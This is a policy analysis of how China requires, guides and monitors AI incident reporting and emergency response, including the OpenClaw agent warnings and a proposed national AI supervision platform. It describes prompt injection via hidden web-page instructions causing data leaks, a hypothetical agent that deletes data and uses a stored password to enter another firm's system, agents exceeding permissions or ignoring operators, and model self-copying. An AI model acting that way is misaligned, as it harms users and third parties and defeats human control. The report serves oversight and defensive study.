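The authorities punish organisations for not reporting incidents. In January 2026 police in Nanchang found that criminals had hijacked the text-message interface of a credit centre's mini-programme and sent more than 140,000 gambling advertisements to over 70,000 phone numbers. The centre had neither activated its emergency plan nor reported the incident, and police penalised both the centre and the manager in charge. 新华网's *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作 全力强化网络空间安全保护和综合治理* (2026) describes this case and nine others, and reports 38,000 cases of neglected network,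 data and personal information duties in the year's police campaign. The ministry's account of the Nanchang case does not mention the CAC's measures, so the police may have relied on the older duty in the Cybersecurity Law. The other cases include a tourist attraction's ticketing system and lockers with face recognition at an amusement park. Together the ten cases show that officials enforce these duties on ordinary systems, but they provide no evidence about AI.

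### Illegal content from a chatbot

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023, contain a reporting duty specific to AI. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with the service must warn the user, restrict their use or cut off their service, keep records, and report the activity to the authorities.

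The reporting duty has no minimum number of views and no deadline in hours. A large provider that followed it literally would be filing reports all day, so companies and regulators presumably have some working idea, not stated in the article, of which cases matter.

This is an AI version of an older rule for websites. Article 49 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, quoted in 贵州广播电视台's *公安部网安局公布2起拒不履行信息网络安全管理义务罪典型案例* (2026), requires network operators to stop illegal posts by their users, remove them, keep records and report. A company that ignores an order to correct its failings can be prosecuted. In the report's two cases, both connected with fraud, company heads received suspended sentences of eight months.

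The 2023 measures come closer to requiring reports of dangerous capabilities than the cybersecurity rules do. If a public chatbot gives a user workable instructions for an explosive, the provider can treat the answer as illegal content or the request as illegal activity, and either would trigger a report before anyone was hurt. However, the measures only cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a company that gets the same answer from an unreleased model during internal testing.

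### Data breaches and software flaws

The data laws require organisations to fix weaknesses but to report only incidents. Under Article 29 of the Data Security Law, an organisation that finds a defect or vulnerability must fix it at once, but it must notify users and the authorities only when a data security incident occurs. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law similarly requires operators to deal with vulnerabilities, viruses and intrusions as they find them, and to report when an event harms cybersecurity. The industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents also defines an incident as an event that has damaged national security, the public interest or someone's lawful rights.

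The Personal Information Protection Law goes further, because its Article 57 applies when a leak, alteration or loss of personal information has happened or may happen. Legislators have therefore already written a duty that covers a danger before it causes damage.

Stricter rules also apply to flaws in products, even if no attacker has used them. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of network products and services to fix security defects, vulnerabilities and other risks they discover, and to tell users and the authorities. Rules from 2021 on vulnerabilities in network products give providers two days to send the details to a platform run by the industry ministry. Article 10 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, gives providers 24 hours to report a defect that endangers national security or the public interest.

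### Do near misses count?

Under the CAC's definition, an alarming test result is not an incident. If a developer finds that its model can write working attack code, no network or data has been harmed and society has not been affected, so the event has no grade and no reporting deadline applies. CMS likewise reads the definition as covering only events that damage national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. A model that broke out of its test environment and reached another machine inside the company might meet the requirement of harm to an information system, but probably not the requirement of an effect on society. If it then broke into an outside party's servers, that party would have an incident to report. It is doubtful that the developer would also have one, although the possible crime would give it reason to go to the police.

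However, the final definition is broad enough to cover many AI failures. The 2023 draft, as Protiviti (2024) summarised it, covered harm to networks, information systems and their data. The final version broadened this by adding harm to "business applications", including vulnerabilities among the causes, and extending the negative effects to the state and the economy. If an AI agent mistakenly deletes a client's order database and costs the client six million yuan, a software defect has damaged data and a business application. The loss is above the threshold, so somebody must report it within four hours. The same would apply if a faulty model shut down hospital appointments for 100,000 people.

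But the definition lists "defects" and "hidden dangers" as causes of harm, so they widen the range of things that can go wrong without removing the requirement that something has gone wrong. The annex refers repeatedly to "threats" to national security, which could cover future damage, but it uses them only to grade an event that is already an incident.

The official form is slightly broader. Its incident types include "latent security risk" and "abnormal incident", and operators can choose "other" as the grade. A developer could use these options to report an alarming test result, though it would have little to write in the compulsory field on impact and damage. The form does not oblige developers to report such results.

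Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law and the 24-hour rule in the data regulations offer the strongest support for the counter-reading, because a defect triggers them even without damage. If users can trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, a regulator could plausibly call that a security defect in a network service that endangers the public interest. The argument is weaker when the model simply has the ability, because a vulnerability usually means a mistake that lets an attacker do something the designer meant to prevent, and a model that is good at chemistry is working as trained. These rules also apply to products and services that a company provides to others, so they would be hard to apply to a model still in the laboratory. The general Emergency Response Law, which requires reporting of abnormal signs of a possible emergency, has no such limit, but it also has no deadline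 in hours and no fine for an unreported near miss. TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services is voluntary, so it adds no duty.

Police can act on network weaknesses before any damage occurs. In November 2026 新华网 reported that police in Xiamen had warned a company for putting a warehouse system into use with an access flaw and without a risk assessment, although no theft was known. After intruders hijacked a telephone system in Quanzhou through a neglected test server, police told companies to stop assuming that test environments carry no risk. The same protection rules cover an AI laboratory's servers. But the offence in these cases was poor network protection, which a developer could avoid while still running a dangerous model.

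A company could still report a bad result voluntarily, but it has reasons to hesitate. DLA Piper advises clients to think carefully before voluntarily reporting even a general incident, since the authorities may then examine the company's other obligations, such as security certification, transfers of data abroad and user consent. The CAC's measures provide leniency for operators that have handled an incident well, but they do not promise it to a developer that reports a near miss. That developer may face an inspection that a competitor avoids by not reporting.

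## What is an AI service expected to do when something goes wrong?

The CAC's reporting rules specify whom a company must notify after an incident and how soon, but not what its engineers should do in the meantime. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, addressed this in September 2025 with a guide whose title translates as "Security Emergency Response Guide for Generative AI Services" (生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南). It is the closest thing China has published to an emergency manual for AI companies. The guide is voluntary, and it suits a chatbot that produces banned text much better than a model that does damage through its own actions.

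### A draft older than Xi's instruction

The guide's basic design predates Xi's April 2025 request to adapt emergency management to AI, although Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* presented the guide as an effort to meet that request. TC260 opened a draft for comment on 18 December 2024 and gave the public until 31 December to respond, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The draft already had ten types of incident and four grades, as MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024) reported. It also had the four response phases of the final version. Xi's speech may still have helped get the guide finished in the five months that followed.

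*Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (China Law & Practice, 2025) dates the final text of the voluntary manual to 15 September 2025, and TC260 published it a week later. In the same month, the CAC issued binding measures requiring companies to report incidents, and TC260 released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists long-term risks.

### The ten categories

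TC260 took its categories for AI from GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents of every kind, as LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains. The table sorts that standard's ten categories into the four kinds of event used here.

| Category | What it covers | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | Viruses, ransomware and similar code | Cybersecurity incident |
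| Cyberattacks | For AI services, tampering with a model or flooding it with requests until it stops working | Cybersecurity incident |
| Data security | Leaks, altered data, and "poisoning", which means planting bad training data to distort a model | Cybersecurity incident |
| Information content | Illegal or harmful material | Content incident, which may also reveal a dangerous capability |
| Equipment and facility failure | Breakdowns of hardware, software or supporting systems | Cybersecurity incident |
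| Operating violations | Misused permissions, unauthorised use, mistakes | Cybersecurity incident, or loss of control if the AI system itself oversteps |
| Latent security risks | Vulnerabilities and faulty configurations | Near miss in cybersecurity, and the nearest fit for a dangerous capability |
| Abnormal behaviour | Unusual access or traffic | Early sign of a cybersecurity incident, possibly of loss of control |
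| Force majeure | Disasters and other outside events that damage systems | Cybersecurity incident |
| Other | Anything that fits nowhere else | Any of the four |

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide has ten categories, while Concordia AI describes only content security, data security and cyberattacks, the three with examples specific to AI. The guide also covers incidents such as a burst pipe in a server room, but under a category that was not designed with AI in mind.

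None of the ten categories is for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The closest is the content category, where TC260's examples include an AI service that shares techniques for cyberattacks, hacking or data theft. This treats dangerous knowledge as a type of illegal speech. The incident is the chatbot's answer, and a filter that blocks the answer resolves it, even though the model is as capable as before. If a model can write attack code but no user has yet gotten it to do so, there is no incident in this category.

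The CAC's reporting form also has a category for latent security risks, which is a more promising place to record an alarming laboratory result because it doesn't require any damage. But a developer would have to stretch the category's meaning to use it this way, since the parent standard applies it to weak points in networks, not to things a model has learned to do.

Concordia AI found that the guide briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but not loss of control or other kinds of dangerous misuse. The consultancy Trivium China described the guide more narrowly in its headline, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), although its summary acknowledged that the guide covered a range of risks, including attacks on AI services. The headline understates the data and network parts, which are ordinary good practice for any online company.

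### How a provider grades an incident

A provider grades an incident by the importance of the affected service and data, the size of the business loss, and the harm to society. The usual four grades run from level 1 (especially major) to level 4 (general).

Under the parent standard, business loss counts in proportion to the importance of what was affected, while harm to society can raise an incident's level without any business loss. TC260's examples for AI fit this approach. Concordia AI cites large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of level 1, though it may cause the provider no financial loss. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of level 2.

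The terms "large-scale" and "mass" leave a lot to the provider's judgement. The annex to the CAC's reporting measures is far more exact, grading events by numbers of people, yuan, minutes and views. A company may therefore grade the same event twice, once with the annex to see whether the law requires a report, and once with the guide to decide how many staff to call in. The two grades can differ, especially for content.

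All three factors measure harm that has happened or is under way. They do not include how close an event came to something worse, or whether the provider could have stopped it. This is a reasonable way to allocate staff during an outage, but near misses get low grades.

### Preparation and monitoring

For the preparation phase, TC260 refers providers to a section of GB/T 20985.1-2017, a national standard that adopts an international one on managing information security incidents. Providers should write a response strategy, set up an incident response team and decide who must be told about a problem and who can order a shutdown. They should also train staff, hold drills and keep their test libraries up to date. For a chatbot, a test library is a set of questions that have produced bad answers or might, which engineers can rerun after every change to the model.

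In the second phase, monitoring and early warning, providers track user inputs, model outputs, model parameters and system traffic in real time, with automated alerts. Inputs can reveal attempts to trick the model, and outputs can reveal whether those attempts worked. A parameter change that no engineer made suggests tampering. A surge in traffic may be an attack meant to overload the service, and unexplained outgoing traffic may be a sign of theft.

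A Chinese provider that already scans every question for political content could also scan for attempts to grow a pathogen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI has used continuous monitoring of its services to find and stop scams, influence operations and malware campaigns. However, monitoring shows only what users ask for, so the provider has to test the model to learn what it could do for a more skilful user. The paper recommends regular tests for dangerous capabilities as the main task of this phase. It also suggests that computing providers look for signs of a model copying itself across their machines, which an AI company watching only its own service would miss.

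### Stopping the service, keeping the evidence, telling the authorities

The handling phase begins when the response team confirms an incident. The team classifies and grades it, activates the matching plan, contains the problem and reports to regulators.

**Suspension and repair.** Concordia AI lists suspending the service and retraining the model as the containment measures. A company can take a chatbot offline in minutes, but retraining may take days or weeks, and engineers then have to check that the new version has no new faults. A company can also suspend only part of a service. In February 2024, Google paused only the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, after users found problems with the pictures. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a precedent for handling an AI incident. For a critically dangerous model, they would also restrict access inside the company, since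 staff and internal software can keep using a model after the public has lost access.

**Rolling back** to an earlier version is often the fastest fix when an update caused the problem. A January 2026 draft from TC260, described below, explicitly asks for this ability. Rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the fault, which is unlikely when the fault comes from something the model learned early in training.

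**Logs.** The guide's monitoring measures produce the records an investigation needs, and the post-incident audit in its review phase would be difficult without them. The binding minimum is in the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. A report to the CAC must also describe how well the operator has preserved the scene. But a network log may show only that a user connected to a chatbot at a certain time. To reconstruct why a model misbehaved, engineers also need the conversation, the exact model version, its hidden instructions and a list of any tools it used.

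**Notifying the authorities.** TC260 lists notifying regulators of significant incidents as a handling task, but adds no deadline to the statutory ones of one to four hours. Including it is useful in practice because a team that has rehearsed grading and reporting is more likely to finish both within four hours.

In the review phase, providers audit the incident, share the lessons, and revise their strategies, manuals and training. Zhang and colleagues favour "blameless" reviews, in which a company investigates what failed without punishing anyone, so that the people closest to the failure speak honestly. This is awkward under Chinese law because the final report to the CAC must cover who was responsible, and managers can face personal fines, which gives engineers a reason to be careful about what they put in the audit.

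### Example one: banned political content at scale

Suppose a chatbot with tens of millions of users receives a routine update and then starts to criticise the party leadership in reply to harmless questions about history. Users post screenshots, and the company finds out two hours later.

The incident is easy to classify because the output is illegal content. On the first factor, the service is important because of its number of users, though no data is involved. The business loss is close to zero as long as the chatbot stays online. The grade therefore depends on the harm to society. If officials saw a threat to national security, the incident would match the example for level 1. If they took a milder view, it might be level 2. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes the earlier draft, under which harmful content that disrupts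 public safety could also count as "Grade 1".

A company that wanted a numerical threshold for severity could borrow one from the CAC's annex, which classes an incident as especially major if illegal content on a hacked site gets a million views. Popular screenshots of the chatbot's output could pass that in an afternoon. The annex would not apply, since nobody hacked the chatbot, but the company would still have to report promptly under the 2023 rules on generative AI.

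The team can respond with tools the company already has. It blocks the topic or takes the chatbot offline, restores the version from before the update, saves the faulty version for study and reports to the CAC. It then updates the test library with the questions that set off the bad answers.

If one user had produced the same answers through an elaborate trick and shown them to nobody, the model's weakness and the category would be the same, but the level would probably be 4.

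### Example two: harmful actions through tools

Suppose a company sells an AI agent to small factories. One factory tells the agent to clear out old orders, but the agent misreads the instruction and deletes the current production schedule. To repair the gap, it uses a password saved on the factory's computer to enter a supplier's system and change the deliveries. The two firms lose a total of three million yuan.

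In March 2026, China's CNCERT warned that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, might misunderstand a user and delete emails or core production data. Zhang and colleagues describe that episode as a limited but real case of an AI system departing from what its user wanted.

The event falls into several categories at once. The deletion is a data security incident. The entry into the supplier's system looks like a cyberattack, but it was caused by a product doing its job badly rather than by an attacker. The event could also be an operating violation, if that category covers software as well as staff, or abnormal behaviour, if people have so far noticed only a strange login.

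The grade is likely to be low because the data matters greatly to the two firms but little to the state, the loss is modest, and the public is unaffected. Level 4 is the natural result, though level 3 is possible if the schedule counts as important data. The CAC's measures would probably not require a report either, since the loss is below five million yuan. The chatbot that wrote forbidden sentences would therefore get a level 1 or 2 response, while an agent that broke into another company's computer on its own initiative would get the lowest, even though a regulator worried about loss of control would want to hear about the agent first.

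Containment is also harder. If the agent runs on the seller's servers, suspending the service stops further actions but doesn't restore the schedule or undo the changes at the supplier. Someone has to cancel the agent's passwords, check every system it could reach and warn the supplier, which is not a customer of the AI company and may not know it has a problem. If the agent runs on the factory's own computer, as open-source agents usually can, the seller may be unable to switch it off. In March 2026 the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body, therefore addressed its OpenClaw advice to the organisations using the software, telling them to monitor for abnormal behaviour and to shut down, trace and fix any risk as soon as they found it.

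It is also unclear whether the guide covers this agent. TC260's national standard for generative AI services defines them as services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public, whereas this agent performs actions for businesses. A seller could still follow the guide, but its terms are written for services that generate content. Chinese regulators wrote separate rules for agents in 2026.

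### What legal weight does the guide have?

A company doesn't break the law by ignoring a TC260 practice guide. Practice guides rank below both mandatory national standards (prefixed GB) and recommended ones (GB/T). TC260's secretariat describes them in their preface as standards-related technical documents that it organises and issues to spread knowledge and offer practical guidance. The emergency guide in this series, TC260-PG-202515A, applies to providers of generative AI services and to the government departments involved in a response, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree.

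The guide may matter more when a company wants permission to launch a chatbot. Providers of public services that can influence opinion must first register their models and pass a security assessment. Under GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard that sets out what to check, they should also have plans for managing security emergencies. A provider that has followed the guide can show such a plan. It would also have a better case for leniency after an incident, because following an emergency plan is one of the CAC's conditions for a lighter penalty.

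It is unclear how strictly officials enforce these expectations. In CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of GB/T 45654-2025, the editors doubt whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The emergency guide has less force still, because it isn't even a recommended standard.

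There is no known public account of a provider using the guide in a real incident, or of a regulator criticising a company for neglecting it. Some companies may well use it internally, since they rarely publicise how they handled an embarrassing failure. The enforcement examples that the CAC published in September 2025 included a face-swapping app whose operator had skipped a mandatory security assessment and had not labelled the altered videos and pictures. The CAC had app stores remove the app under binding rules on deepfakes and generative AI. The best evidence that anyone relies on the guide is that TC260 itself has based a later document on it.

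### What came after it in 2026

In January 2026 the secretariat released TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) for comment. This draft set of general rules for the safe use of AI in every industry covers an AI system from planning to retirement. It refers readers to the 2025 guide for monitoring and emergency plans, but calls for operators to have capabilities well beyond those in that guide.

At the planning stage, an organisation should consider how the system could affect life and property, and prepare for one-click human takeover, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown. These measures are based on the principle that humans keep ultimate control. The organisation should also name one person with primary responsibility for safety and record major decisions, such as the choice of model and data, so that investigators can trace responsibility after a major incident.

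Once an AI system is running, its operator should have an emergency plan and, for major incidents, the means to shut the system down or switch to a backup. A backup matters in a hospital or a bank, where switching off a system can itself cause harm. If an AI system shares physical space with people, as a robot does, those people should have an easy way to stop it by hand if it goes out of control. The likely danger there is a machine that won't stop moving, but a manual stop is also useful against other forms of lost control.

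The draft does not make clear whether some of these provisions are requirements or recommendations. Chinese standards distinguish 应 ("shall") from 宜 ("should"), but the draft's sentence on emergency shutdown uses both in a row, apparently an editing slip, so either could be intended. Because the draft is a practice guide, the choice would affect emphasis, not legal force.

After a major incident, the operator should repeat its safety tests and, if the protections have failed, return to the planning stage and redesign them. The drafters also encourage operators to arrange in advance for relief payments for serious injuries. Operators would make these payments immediately, without first settling who was at fault, because responsibility for an AI system's behaviour is hard to establish.

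The advice on retiring a system could conflict with an investigation. Operators are advised to make the model's parameters, training data and configuration files impossible to recover, keeping only what they strictly need to retain. If a company withdraws a model because the model did something alarming, those files are the best evidence of why. The exception would allow the company to keep them, but the advice doesn't list incidents as a reason to do so.

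The 2026 draft names 22 organisations among its contributors, including CNCERT, a data centre of the Ministry of Emergency Management, two state banks, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business). The 2025 guide has no such list, as TC260 issued it in the name of its secretariat. The emergency ministry, which is absent from most Chinese AI rules, has therefore had some part in writing advice on AI safety.

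China is also working on the subject internationally. In August 2026, its industry ministry, two Chinese technology companies and a South Korean university submitted a revised draft on managing security incidents in generative AI services, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The draft was for a September meeting of the ITU's security study group. It covers almost the same topic as TC260's guide, but its government sponsor is a different part of the Chinese state, and nothing in the title or list of sponsors connects the two. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law.

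## Who watches for AI risks, and who issues warnings?

In its guide, TC260 asks AI companies to monitor their own services. Several state bodies also watch for AI risks, but each looks for the kinds of problems it handled before chatbots existed, such as hacking, software flaws, banned content or espionage. That was enough for them to spot the security problems of a popular AI agent in early 2026 and warn the public. There is no public evidence that any of them regularly sees what Chinese companies train or what an unreleased model can do.

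| Body | Signals it receives | What it can see inside an AI company | Form of its warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNCERT | Network traffic, incident and vulnerability reports | Servers that face the internet | Risk alerts and technical guidelines |
| National vulnerability databases | Reports from researchers and software makers | Flaws in a named product | Entries with a severity rating and, often, a fix |
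| CAC | Registration files, user complaints, inspections, published content | The public service, plus what the company files or inspectors request | Correction orders, removals, campaign results |
| Industry ministry | Vulnerability reports, checks on telecoms and industrial systems | Products and their installations | Risk warnings to users and industries |
| Ministry of Public Security | Crime reports, inspections, security registrations | How well the company protects its network | Penalties, published cases, advice |
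| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence, tips from the public | Potentially a lot, in an espionage case | Articles on its WeChat account |

The third column is partly an inference from each body's powers, because Chinese agencies disclose little about their technical access.

### Attacks and software flaws

CNCERT, which has been under the CAC since 2018, watches network traffic for signs of attack, such as office computers contacting a server known to belong to hackers or a flood of requests to one website. It can tell when an AI company's server is under attack or badly configured, as it can for any other company, but not what the server is computing.

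China has three national databases of software flaws. They are run by CNCERT, the industry ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers have long linked to the Ministry of State Security. The industry ministry's database collects the flaws that companies must report in their own products. An entry usually names the product, the affected versions and the severity. This format suits AI agents fairly well, since much of an agent is ordinary code wrapped around a model. It doesn't suit a model that has become good at breaking into computers, because that ability isn't a fault in a particular version that a patch could fix.

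### Complaints and inspections

The CAC is best placed to monitor AI services that are open to the public. Companies register their models with it before launch, and afterwards its staff can use the services like anyone else. In June 2026 its reporting centre opened a special section for public complaints about AI applications to support a clean-up campaign, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area*. By the end of July the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 digest.

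Those totals show that the CAC can act on a large scale against what it finds. But complaints come from people whom a service has offended, cheated or harmed, and someone who got help carrying out a cyberattack has no reason to complain.

Inspections reveal a little more. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin Xin, 2026) describes a Beijing company's app that let users upload AI avatars and collected data on which other apps they installed and deleted. The CAC warned and fined the company and ordered it to correct this. An inspector could find such behaviour by running the app on a phone and recording the data it sends, without visiting the company.

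When TC260's third AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technical support centre, told the state broadcaster that China urgently needed to fill a gap in regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails (央视新闻, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Testers would need access to a company's data and code to find polluted data or backdoors. An official at a CAC research institute told the broadcaster that assessment would combine companies' own checks, third-party verification, and re-checks and spot checks by regulators. That would give regulators such access, but the framework is guidance, not law (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026).

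### Police and state security

The police learn about AI companies mainly through crime reports and "graded protection" (等级保护), a scheme that sorts information systems into five levels according to the harm their failure would cause. Operators of the more important systems register them with the police and pay licensed assessors to test their defences. According to the Global Times report *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026), a centre under the Ministry of Public Security and a national engineering research centre published a white paper in January 2026 on applying the scheme to generative AI, compiled with 30 organisations. The white paper explores how the scheme could work but adds no duty. At the event where it was released, a legal scholar was still urging the government to pass a dedicated regulation on graded protection.

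The division of labour is unclear even for illegal content, where regulators have the most experience. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian (2026) argue in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究* that the police, the CAC and the industry ministry have vague and overlapping duties over AI-generated content, and that this weakens supervision. They want clear boundaries and a mechanism for the three agencies to share information. They work at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so they have an interest in how officials draw those boundaries, but their criticism is credible because it describes a problem on their own side.

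The Ministry of State Security probably has the strongest legal power to inspect a company. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, its officers can inspect an organisation's electronic equipment and programs with a senior officer's approval. That power exists to catch spies and data leaks, and a model's high score on a test of dangerous biology knowledge is not in itself evidence of either.

The ministry usually publishes its public warnings as WeChat articles. In June 2026 it warned about "AI relay stations", intermediaries that sell access to several language models through one account (MLex, *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models*, 2026). Relay stations also make monitoring harder, because a developer that spots dangerous requests may be able to trace them only as far as the relay.

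### From a bug to a public warning

The official notices about OpenClaw are the clearest example of these bodies warning the public about AI software. The open-source agent appeared in November 2025, and Chinese users call it the "lobster" after its logo. It runs on a user's computer and follows instructions in everyday language to read files, handle email and operate other programs. This requires nearly full control of the computer, so an attacker who takes over the agent can take over the computer too.

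The first known signal came from outside the Chinese state. In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst discovered a flaw in OpenClaw, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), published on 4 February. China's industry ministry issued its own warning on a Thursday, probably in early February, since the software had been popular for only a few weeks. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks* reports that the ministry found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings. The ministry probably didn't need access to anyone's computer to find them, because older versions accepted connections from any network through a fixed port (a numbered entry point), and anyone scanning the internet for that port could list the exposed machines.

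The number of known flaws then grew quickly. By 28 February researchers had disclosed at least 110, and code to exploit three of them was public. The security company SecurityScorecard had counted more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the public internet. Both figures are in *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, an analysis posted by Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College in Fujian province.

On the evening of 10 March, CNCERT issued a risk alert that called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and said the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation (China Daily, 2026). Several medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities were already public, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). CNCERT also said that careless installation and use had already caused serious security problems (Liao and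 Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026).

CNCERT described an attack specific to AI, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an agent reads and follows them, and the user's sensitive information leaks out (The Hacker News (2026)). The alert also covered accidental deletions, which need no attacker.

CNCERT published the alert on WeChat as advice. It was not one of the colour-coded warnings under the Emergency Response Law, so it did not oblige any local government to activate an emergency plan.

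An institute under the industry ministry warned of a more alarming possibility in factories. Its notice, reproduced in 环球网's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报*, covers OpenClaw on the workstations that control production. The institute said the agent could exceed its permissions, ignore an operator's legitimate orders and issue wrong commands, which might stop a production line, wreck equipment or cause an accident. This would be close to a small-scale loss of control. The institute presented it as a possible result of the agent's high permissions and did not claim to have seen it happen.

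On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China followed up with guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Cloud providers may be the most important of these audiences, because a provider that makes its one-click installation safer protects thousands of customers who will never read the guidelines.

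The warnings reached many institutions. 中国科学院大学's *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives staff and students a command to check whether their copy is exposed and tells them to replace any stored access keys. A notice from a Shanghai college, 上海建桥学院's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, describes the program in nearly the same words as the CNCERT alert and adds a warning about strangers who charge to install it. Thailand's computer emergency team passed on the Chinese advice on 16 March (ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026)). According to a second-hand account from an Indonesian university, Universitas Gadjah Mada's *OpenClaw Usage Surges, UGM Expert Warns of Data Security Risks* (2026), Beijing also forbade public bodies, state firms and large banks to install OpenClaw on work computers. If so, the ban was much stronger than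 any of the public notices.

It is harder to tell whether the notices made Chinese computers safer. The Shanghai college cites more than 340,000 exposed copies worldwide, well over twice the February count. However, the two figures may come from different methods, and neither is specific to China.

The warning system worked reasonably well in this case. CNCERT issued its alert about six weeks after DepthFirst's discovery, which is slow for a single flaw but acceptable for a program that was still spreading. It helped a great deal that outsiders could study OpenClaw's code and that warned users could take simple steps, such as closing the port or uninstalling the program.

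### What a network monitor cannot see

Outsiders cannot examine a model that is still in a company's laboratory, and it has no users to warn. Network monitors also have very little to detect.

Training takes place among thousands of chips inside a data centre, and the traffic between them never crosses the public internet. An official might infer from electricity use or chip purchases that a company was training something large, but not what the model was learning. Internal testing leaves even fewer traces. If a developer finds that its model can plan an attack on a power grid, the only record may be a score in a file on the company's own server. Theft is the most likely exception, because a thief copying a large model has to move an enormous file out of the building, which an alert network team might notice.

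After a chatbot is released, most of its conversations with users are encrypted in transit. Someone monitoring the network can see that a phone contacted the chatbot, when, and roughly how much data passed, but not the words, so a request for a recipe looks much the same as a request for help with a pathogen. Only the provider has the full text. When the model runs on the user's own device, there may be no traffic at all. In July 2026, the CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed registration.

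A provider can see much more because users' work passes through its own model. In September 2026, the American company Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used its Claude model for an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Martin writes that Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Whether the Chinese authorities had noticed them is unknown.

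Published content is much easier to police than a capability, which can stay hidden until someone uses it. A rumour can't spread unless people see it. Attacks are also visible, because they have to reach the victim's machine.

Many AI failures do not look like attacks. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said at the January meeting on graded protection that exercises between attacking and defending teams were of little help in most uses of AI, because most of the problems were internal failures with no attacker. Wu was promoting his own theory of how to build safety into a system's design, so he had a reason to stress the limits of conventional testing, but the OpenClaw notices support his point. An agent that deletes the wrong files is using permissions its owner gave it, and from outside this looks like normal work.

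### The platform that Chen Yixin wants

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, proposed something closer to a single monitoring system for AI. Writing in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's own magazine, he called for an AI security supervision platform to strengthen risk monitoring and provide early warnings. He also asked for closer coordination between departments and stronger security reviews, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The newspaper's account does not specify an operator, budget or deadline for the platform, or whether AI companies would have to connect to it.

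Chen made the proposal almost 17 months after the Politburo session, which suggests that China still had no such platform. The article's opening, translated by David Cowhig (2026), supports this reading, since Chen writes that China must "accelerate the establishment" of a system for preventing and controlling AI security risks. Alternatively, several agencies may already have had monitoring tools that Chen wanted to connect, perhaps with a larger role for his own ministry. Even in that case, the agencies were not yet sharing their findings in a way that satisfied one of the country's best-informed officials.

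Other official statements from 2026 also suggest that China had not yet built an AI risk monitoring and warning system. In July, Xi called on the World AI Conference to "promote the building of" systems for "technical monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response". His audience was international, so he may have meant other countries as well. But *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a Xinhua article that illustrates the remark with Chinese achievements, lists the amended Cybersecurity Law, rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and ethical standards. It does not mention a monitoring or warning system, which state journalists would have had good reason to include if one existed.

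*加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), published in *People's Daily* on 1 December, calls on China to "establish and improve" (健全) mechanisms for safety monitoring, warning and emergency response, along with regular risk consultations, joint supervision across departments and emergency drills. The article is weaker evidence than Chen's because 健全 can apply to a mechanism that already exists in part. Zhang also heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, which makes him a scholar-official in one region and not a regulator.

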